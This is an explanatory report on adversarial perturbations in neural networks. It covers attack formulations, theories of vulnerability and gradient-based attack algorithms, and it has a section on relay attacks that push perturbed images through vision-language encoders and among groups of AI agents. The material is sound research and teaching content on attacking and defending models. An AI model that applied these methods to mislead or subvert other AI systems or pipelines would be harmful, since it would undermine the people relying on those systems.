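# Adversarial perturbations in deep neural networks and relay attacks

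## What an adversarial perturbation is and what a relay attack is

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong output. In the usual example, a program shifts the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it as something else. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers have produced similar effects with emails, computer files and radio signals.

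In many systems, the output of one neural network becomes the input of the next. In a relay attack, the perturbation takes effect by passing from one part of such a system to another. Most of what makes relay attacks possible is already present in the simpler case of one attacker and one network.

### The attacker's problem

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

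The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For classifiers, it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) and changes the weights to reduce the loss.

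An attacker does the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The gradient is now a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. If the number for one value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. As the attacker nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss, the correct label becomes less and less probable.

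With no limit on the nudging this would be trivial, since the attacker could just swap a picture of a dog for a picture of a cat. The formal problem therefore includes a limit. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, state it in what has become the standard way:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

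Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the classifier, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The double bars are a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. All images within the budget form a "norm ball" around the original, and the attacker searches that ball for the image with the highest loss.

The most common norm is L-infinity, the largest change to any single value. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because no value can go below zero. Every value in the image can change by the full eight steps at once. Wang and colleagues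 ran their comparisons at 16/255, twice that budget.

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Budgets in the two norms don't convert into each other, so a value of ε means very little unless the norm is given. If all 150,528 values change by 8/255, the L2 length is about 12. If only one value changes, from 0 to 255, the L2 length is 1, but the change is about 32 times the L-infinity budget of 8/255.

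### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong output chosen by the attacker. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore minimises the loss for the chosen label instead of maximising it for the correct one. Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a task with a thousand classes can succeed with any of 999. Older security papers may use these terms differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs or users, and refers to "specific" and "generic" errors where this report refers to targeted and untargeted attacks.

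The attacker's access matters at least as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the network's weights and can compute the gradient directly. Any attack with less access is called black-box, which covers two quite different situations. In one, the attacker can send queries to the network and read the replies, which may include the scores or only the final label. In the other, the attacker has no contact with the network before the attack. That attacker has to compute the perturbation on a model they do hold, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the victim model, the one the attack is meant to fool. The tendency of perturbations to carry over from one model to another is called transferability. The taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST (2025) has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

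Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker with no access to a model still knows something about it. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and if they also know that it sorts animals, they can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli also use a middle category, "gray-box", for an attacker who knows the kind of model and how it represents its inputs but has neither the weights nor the training data.

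Researchers score all these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues divide the number of adversarial examples that the victim model mislabels by the number tried. Their test set has 1,000 images, so 800 mislabelled images would give a rate of 80%. If the model already mislabels 50 of the clean images, the success rate starts at nearly 5% before any perturbation, unless the experimenters first remove those images.

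### Two papers from 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the deep networks that made them famous. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a simple filter while leaving it readable. In 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented a general method for such attacks (the open copy dates from 2017).

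They treated the classifier as a function that gives high values to malicious inputs and low values to legitimate ones, and used gradient descent to lower the value. In each round, their program computes the gradient and changes the input slightly in a direction that lowers the value. If the input is now farther from the original than permitted, the program moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps no longer lower the value. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the classifier labeled an altered "3" as a "7", although the image looked only faintly like a 7. The total change was limited to 5,000 brightness steps across 784 pixels, an average of about six per pixel.

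Their main test, on malicious PDF files, shows how much a sensible budget depends on the type of data. Removing objects from a PDF tends to break it, but adding them is easy, so the attacker could only increase keyword counts, and the budget was the number of keywords added. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted counts and compares the sum with a threshold. Attackers who built a surrogate from just 100 sample files, labelled by querying the victim classifier, did only slightly worse than attackers with full knowledge.

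Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these tests, but only because the search stalled. Their output was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient there was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, it no longer stalled, and the attack worked on neural networks too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same vulnerability in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed the problem the other way round. Where the standard formula fixes the budget and looks for the greatest loss, they fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

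minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here r is the perturbation and l is the label the attacker wants. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they used an approximation, which was good enough. In their best-known pictures, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labels perturbed versions of ordinary photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

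Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the network still labeled about half correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, computed for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of the same or greater size usually has little effect, so the direction of the change matters. They also found that some of their perturbed images fooled networks trained separately on different images.

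*DeepFool* (2015), a later attack paper, defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that flips the label. The looser definition, any change within the budget that produces a wrong output, suits relay attacks better because a perturbation that has to survive several stages of processing may well need to be larger than the minimum.

### Relay attacks, from car keys to neural networks

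In security engineering, "relay attack" is an established term for an attack that involves no perturbation. The textbook case is the theft of a keyless car. The car sends out a weak signal that reaches a metre or two. A key that picks it up answers with a stronger signal, which can travel up to about 100 metres, and the car unlocks. One thief holds an antenna near the door handle, and an accomplice holds another near the owner, who may be in a supermarket. Their equipment carries the car's signal from the first antenna to the second, and the key answers as if the car were beside it.

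*Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (Francillon, Danev and Capkun, 2011) showed that this attack worked on ten car models from eight manufacturers, with equipment costing between 100 and 1,000 dollars. The relay passed on the signal without interpreting or modifying it. Strong encryption did not help because the key's reply was genuine. The attack worked because the cars were designed on the assumption that any key they could communicate with was nearby.

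Thieves took up the method, and *Hold the Door!* (Joo, Choi and Lee, 2020) cites security-camera footage of such thefts in Germany and the United Kingdom. The paper also describes a longer-range version that forwards the key's reply as well. The German automobile club ADAC has tested 850 cars over ten years and still finds about 30% of them inadequately protected, according to Autorevue's *Keyless Go* (2026). Ultra-wideband radio, the most effective remedy, measures the distance to the key directly by timing how long the signal takes to travel.

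Chained neural networks contain a similar assumption. Suppose a first network f turns an image x into an intermediate result f(x), and a second network g turns f(x) into the final answer. Usually, g does not check whether f(x) describes the image accurately. An attacker can exploit this from outside the chain or from inside it.

An attacker outside the system perturbs only the image. The attacker now tries to maximise L(g(f(x + δ)), y), with the budget still on the image. The first network works as designed and passes on the effect of the perturbation. In a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, this first network is the encoder, which turns the image into a vector of numbers for the later stages. If the perturbation shifts that vector far enough, the language part describes something that isn't in the picture. *AESOP* (2026) concerns pipelines in which the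 first model's output determines which models run next, so a perturbed input can steer the system into the branch that needs the most computation and slow it down.

In an attack from inside, the attacker controls a node that forwards data between f and g, called a compromised relay, and adds the perturbation there. The attacker tries to maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y). The budget now applies to the intermediate signal, which no person looks at, so the limit may be transmission power or whatever a monitoring system would flag. This attack requires much more access, because the attacker must control a working part of the system, but the perturbation no longer has to survive the first network. Because the compromised relay alters what it forwards, it is closer to a man-in-the-middle attack than to the relay attack used by car thieves.

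What counts as a relay is a matter of convention. Every deep network passes the effect of a perturbation from one layer to the next, and calling each of those steps a relay would make the term too broad to be useful. The term is useful when the parts are separable, either because different people trained or run them, or because an engineer could replace one without changing the others.

The vocabulary is not settled either. Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener (2026), in *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay*, use "relay attack" for a malicious radio relay that adds a learned perturbation to the signal it forwards, which is a compromised relay in the sense above. Work on unwitting components mostly uses other terms. *Agent Smith* (2024) and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) study perturbed images that spread among groups of AI agents, and use terms from epidemiology,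 describing the attack as "infectious" and affected agents as "infected". *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), which studies language models arranged so that weaker ones answer first and stronger ones take over when needed, uses the term "cascade failure". A literature search for "relay attack" will miss most of this work and return many results about car keys.

Relay attacks are also easy to confuse with transfer attacks, since in both a perturbation affects a model other than the one it was first applied to. In a transfer attack, the two models are not connected. The attacker computes the perturbation offline on the surrogate, then gives the same adversarial example to the victim, and the attack works if the two models have similar weaknesses. In a relay attack, the models are connected within one running system, and the second receives whatever the first sends it, though they may be otherwise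 unrelated.

A realistic attack can need both transfer and relay. Someone without access to a company's vision-language model might compute a perturbation on a public encoder, hoping that it also fools the company's encoder and that the error then passes to the language model. If 60% of the perturbations fooled the company's encoder, and half of those errors reached the final answer, the attack would succeed 30% of the time by that route. An experiment that gives the attacker the system's own encoder measures only how often encoder errors reach the final answer, so its success rate will look higher.

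## Theories of why small perturbations work

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, the first guesses at a cause were overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. On that view, the boundary between classes is so contorted that small pockets of error lie close to every image. This does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, which should have their pockets in different places. Researchers have since proposed better explanations, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a theory paper, still finds no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

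### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best plan is to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

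ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values.

Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 150,528 values in a colour image a weight of size 0.01. Changing one value by 2/255 moves the score by about 0.00008. If an attacker changes every value by that amount, each in the direction that pushes the score the same way, the score moves by about 11.8. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. The total then grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388, and is typically about 0.03. If the weights have random signs and the pixel values are around 0.5, the clean image's score is typically about 2 above or below zero, so the crafted perturbation easily reverses its sign, while the random one has almost no effect.

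With the same weights, the same change to a 28 by 28 digit would move the score by only 0.06. That comparison exaggerates the effect of image size, since networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights. If the weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, the attacker's effect still grows, but only with that square root. A compromised relay that alters a vector of 512 numbers has 294 times fewer numbers to change than someone who alters the image. To move the score by the same amount, it must change each number 294 times as much if the weights are the same size, or about 17 times as much under the square-root rule.

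Designers of deep networks choose nonlinear components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The most common, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the gradient at an input should therefore remain a good guide to the network's behaviour some distance away. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, fooled a deep network on 89.4% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST test set, at a generous L-infinity budget of 0.25. They also tested an RBF network, a much less linear model whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It mislabelled 55.4% of the adversarial digits made for it, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues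 tried were hard to train.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. A ReLU network is made up of exactly linear pieces, and on a strict reading of the explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. The paper found that the path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does, and took this as a refutation. But it refutes only the strict reading. The attack requires only that the slope stay roughly the same from one piece to the next, which is possible even when the path crosses a great many pieces.

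### Theorems about random networks

Mathematicians have proved that the slope does stay roughly the same in networks with random weights. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied a network with one hidden layer and d input values, which assigns the class by the sign of its score. They scaled the input to an L2 length of √d. With high probability, the score's size and the gradient's length are then both around 1, and the gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. One step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign. That step is about a constant times 1/√d of the input's length, and 1/√d is about 0.26% for 150,528 values.

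The most recent theorem in this line comes from Daniely and Mehalel (2026), *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, and covers random networks of the convolutional kind, long used for images. Suppose that the score is at most a, that the gradient has length at least C, and that it changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient then keeps a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The hard part of the proof is showing that random networks meet the three conditions. The result requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and smooth components, which excludes the ReLU itself.

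In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) covered ReLU networks of any fixed depth. They also found that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attacker cannot flip it.

These theorems hold for any fixed input, including a photograph. But they assume random weights, which deployed networks don't have because they have been trained. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training.

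### Geometry in many dimensions

Other theorems need no assumption about the network. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions almost all of a shape can lie close to the edge of any sizeable region. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, about 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of any given equator.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave a ReLU network the deliberately simple task of distinguishing points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000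 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They then proved that this is unavoidable for any model that makes even rare errors. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million still gives only about 0.23. The errors lie farthest from everything else if they all sit in a cap around one pole. But since most of the surface is near the equator, even a cap holding 1% of it reaches almost that far.

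Gilmer and colleagues showed that their bound for spheres does not carry over to real images. For MNIST, they constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had its errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the network could in principle be about five times as robust. Unlike a sphere, which is equally wide in every direction, the digits vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest.

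Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, treated as points in a cube where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

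1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the peak density of the class. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly through the cube and rises as they cluster. In a cube with 150,528 dimensions, the probability is above 99.9% when U = 1 and ε = 1, although opposite corners are 388 apart.

But an image drawn uniformly from the cube looks like static, and real photographs are heavily clustered. If knowing a pixel's neighbours narrows its value to half the range, the class fills only 1/2^150,528 of the cube. U is then at least 2^150,528, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of only 12. If photographs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, as many researchers suspect, U is infinite. For L-infinity budgets of the usual size, the formula gives no guarantee even when U = 1.

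Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of dimensions does not by itself make a problem vulnerable. If every pixel of a digit becomes a 2 by 2 block, the image has four times as many values, but the image and the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier both double in length, so the perturbation is no smaller relative to the image. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The photographs were far easier to attack, which they attribute to the photographs' greater variety. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does find an effect of dimension in its experiments, and extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks. The two findings are compatible because the doubling rule concerns the best possible classifier, while ordinarily trained classifiers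 did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits.

*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the sphere bound to other distributions, including Gaussian ones, but nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. As *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out, the argument fails for natural images if they all lie deep inside their class regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, seems right to conclude that geometry probably does not fully explain the adversarial examples seen in practice.

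The sphere experiment weakened another popular idea, that networks fail only on inputs unlike any real data. The search stayed on the sphere, so every misclassified point it found was a legitimate member of its class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that likewise found adversarial examples among inputs that fit the data. The 2026 paper itself proposes that the set of inputs a network perceives as belonging to a class has far too many dimensions, and that robustness requires reducing that number.

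### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. In other words, it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Useful features that fail this test are "non-robust", or fragile. Ordinary training rewards only correlation, so a network learns both kinds.

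Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, A classifies 84% of inputs correctly and B 98%, so a good classifier relies mostly on B. But a shift of 0.2 turns a typical B value for one class into a typical value for the other, while the same shift in A hardly matters.

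Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain features like B. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked one of the ten classes at random, perturbed the image so that a standard network would assign it to that class, and labelled it with that class. Each perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. To a person, the images look like ordinary pictures with random labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. When they repeated the experiment on larger photographs from nine groups of animals, with a limit of 3, the new network got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for one trained normally.

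A second version replaced the random labels by giving every class the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs were labeled "frog". The visible content now predicted the labels perfectly, and a network that learned from it would call every clean dog a frog. But the new network scored 43.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 64.4% on the animal photographs, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for clean images.

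The journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper the same year. In it, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network cannot learn a good classifier from them, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that fragile features need not be the only cause, and that networks will use fragile features that are useful unless something in the training discourages it.

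Gabriel Goh objected that a perturbation towards "ship" might also add a faint trace of the features people use to recognise ships, and that the network could be learning from that. He measured this leakage in the random-label set and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the fixed-rule version, where the visible features point strongly to the wrong class. Goh also noticed that the formal definition allows contrived features that combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition is too loose, but reply that if the networks had learned only such combinations, they would have failed on clean images.

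Some researchers also doubt that these features are real properties of the objects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines them under other kinds of training and disagrees with Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, raises the possibility that they are artifacts that happen to predict labels. An attacker can use a pattern that comes from the camera or from how the dataset was assembled just as well as a real property of the object, provided that the victim model learned it too.

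### More features than dimensions

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer that outputs 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using such a layer, so the directions for different classes have to overlap. Researchers call this packing superposition. It normally does little harm, because any one image activates only a few features. When the network reads out feature j, it gets

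a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

where a_i is how strongly feature i is active, v_i is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. If 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker shifts each by 0.05 in the helpful direction, the readout rises by 0.5 without any change in feature j itself. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied to features instead of pixels.

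Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy network that squeezes 100 features through 20 units and reconstructs them. The network packs in more features when those features are rarer in the training data. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with the amount of packing, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, they used adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). This reduced the packing, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features.

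The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a full-size image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 that others had trained to different levels of robustness. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features at a time. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust classifiers. This could be because robust classifiers have less superposition, which was the only explanation Gorton and Lewis could think of. It could also be because their outputs vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap less.

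Gorton and Lewis also argue that the damage can compound, because false features in one layer become part of the input to the next. Their argument doesn't require the layers to belong to the same network, so it should apply equally to an encoder and the language model that processes its output. Their experiments, however, covered only single networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best possible perturbation from the arrangement of features in a small linear network. A standard gradient attack found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0. This match is limited evidence, since in a linear network the gradient points almost exactly in the predicted direction anyway. Their tests on vision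 transformers, a newer kind of image network, are more informative. They inserted a narrow layer before the final one to force superposition, and the attacks had the predicted structure. They regard superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Predictions about transfer, size and training

The accounts differ most clearly on why perturbations transfer between models. The theorems about random networks cannot explain it. Two networks with independent random weights have almost perpendicular gradients in high dimensions, so a perturbation computed on one would have almost no effect on the other. The geometric theorems show that every point has an error nearby, but they don't explain why two models should share it. Transfer must come from training on similar data.

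Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and should therefore agree even on the wrong label. They made adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on two simpler models, a shallow linear classifier and an RBF network, the latter chosen for its nonlinearity. When the deep network and the simpler model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time for the linear classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. The linear classifier's higher rate supports the proposal, but the RBF network also agreed far more often than the 11% expected from picking among the nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, though it could equally mean that all three models had picked up the same fragile features.

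On the fragile-features account, perturbations should transfer best to models that learn the same features as the surrogate. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the fixed-rule set of mislabelled images, which they had made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This matches the prediction, though five architectures is a small sample. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in the two models became more alike. These explanations are broadly compatible, since similar data could produce similar features, arrangements and gradients. Later transfer experiments measure the agreement between gradients directly.

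The sphere bound is the same for every model, whatever its size. Gilmer and colleagues checked it on 60 trained networks, the largest with eight layers and 29 million weights, and all of them fell close to the same theoretical curve. Superposition suggests that size could matter, because a wider network has more room for the same features. They should then overlap less, unless the network uses the extra room to store more features. Gorton and Lewis did not test this on real classifiers of different sizes, since all the ones they examined were ResNet-18s.

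The predictions about training have had the clearest tests. If the linear explanation is right, training on images with random noise should not help, because the noise cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of noise, and their attack still succeeded on 86.2% and 90.4% of digits, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the success rate to 17.9%, although that network was also larger.

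On the spheres, a model can become more robust only by making fewer errors, but a model trained on photographs can become more robust while making more errors on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 90.8%.

If the fragile features are in the data, removing them before ordinary training should also make a network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under the same attack, compared with zero under attack for a network trained on the original images. This gain came from changing only the data, but 21.9% is well below the robust network's 70.9%, and making the images required a robust network.

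## Attack algorithms tested with full access to the network

In a white-box experiment, researchers have access to a network's weights, run an attack on a set of test images, and feed the altered pixel values directly into the network. A changed label shows that an adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size, but if the label stays the same, a better search might still find one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an attack can only give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and that a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

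Experiments with full access to the network estimate the worst case for a known model. They leave out how an attacker would get the weights, how the altered input would reach the system, and whether a wrong output would do any harm. Full access is a realistic assumption for a model with published weights or a system built around a public encoder, but not for a company's private model.

Fixed-budget attacks look for the perturbation within ε that gives the highest loss. Researchers usually report robust accuracy for these attacks, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly both before and after the attack. Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and the main result is the average size of those perturbations. The success rates in the original papers are now mostly of historical interest because the networks were small by current standards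 and most had no defence.

### L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

The smallest-change problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed is hard to solve because its condition, "the network outputs label l", is either true or false and has no gradient to follow. They replaced the condition with a penalty. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the attack solves

minimise c × ‖r‖₂² + L(x + r, l), with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

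where L is now the loss for the label the attacker wants. The constant c sets the price of distortion. If c is too high, the search stays close to the original image and the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The program therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. The attack takes its name from its solver, L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing.

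The L-BFGS attack found very small perturbations but was slow. *DeepFool* reports that the attack took more than 50 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, against a network trained on CIFAR-10. At that speed, generating one adversarial version of each of the 50,000 training images would take about a month, which is too slow for adversarial training on any useful scale.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues removed that cost by computing the gradient only once:

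x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and sign replaces each component of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attack took 0.18 seconds on the same laptop and network.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at an L-infinity budget of 0.25. With all ten digits and the same budget, a shallow classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the perturbed images. A deep network mislabelled 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1. That budget isn't a tenth of the brightness range, because Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled the images first.

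The method is weak because it relies on the gradient at the original image all the way to the edge of the budget. *DeepFool* reports that on some datasets the one-step attack failed on some images even with a very large ε. Researchers still use it as a minimum test. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), it serves as a lower bound on attack strength, and a model that fails against it does not count as meaningfully robust.

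### Several small steps instead of one

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the single step into many and recomputed the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a pixel value moves more than ε from the original, the clip function returns it to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one brightness level per step, taking 10 steps for ε = 8/255 and 20 steps for ε = 16/255.

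A classifier with only two inputs shows why this helps. Suppose it takes two brightness values, a and b, and computes the score

s = 10 × (a − 0.45) × (b − 0.6) + 0.2

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The boundary, where the score s is zero, is a curve. The image to attack is a cat with a = 0.4 and b = 0.4, which has a score of 0.3. With a budget of 0.2, each value must stay between 0.2 and 0.6. The attacker wants to lower the score, which is the same as raising the loss for "cat".

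The slope of the score is 10 × (b − 0.6) in the direction of a, and 10 × (a − 0.45) in the direction of b. At the original image these are −2 and −0.5, so raising either value should lower the score. The fast gradient sign method raises both by the full 0.2, to (0.6, 0.6). Based on the initial slopes, the score should fall by 0.5, to −0.2, but it falls only to 0.2, and the classifier still outputs "cat". Once a has passed 0.45, raising b raises the score, which the one-step attack can't account for because it uses only the slopes at the original image.

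Three steps of 0.1 do better:

| Step | Slope for a | Slope for b | New point (a, b) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.10 |
| 3 | −2 | +1.5 | (0.6, 0.3) | −0.25 |

After the first step, the slope for b has changed sign, so the attack starts lowering b again. The label becomes "dog" at the second step. The third step would take a to 0.7, but the clip returns it to 0.6. Every point is within the one-step attack's budget.

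Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on the Inception v3 network, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2/255, but raising the budget made little difference until about 32/255. The iterated attack was stronger at budgets below 48/255. They also tried a targeted version, which pushed each image toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. It made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

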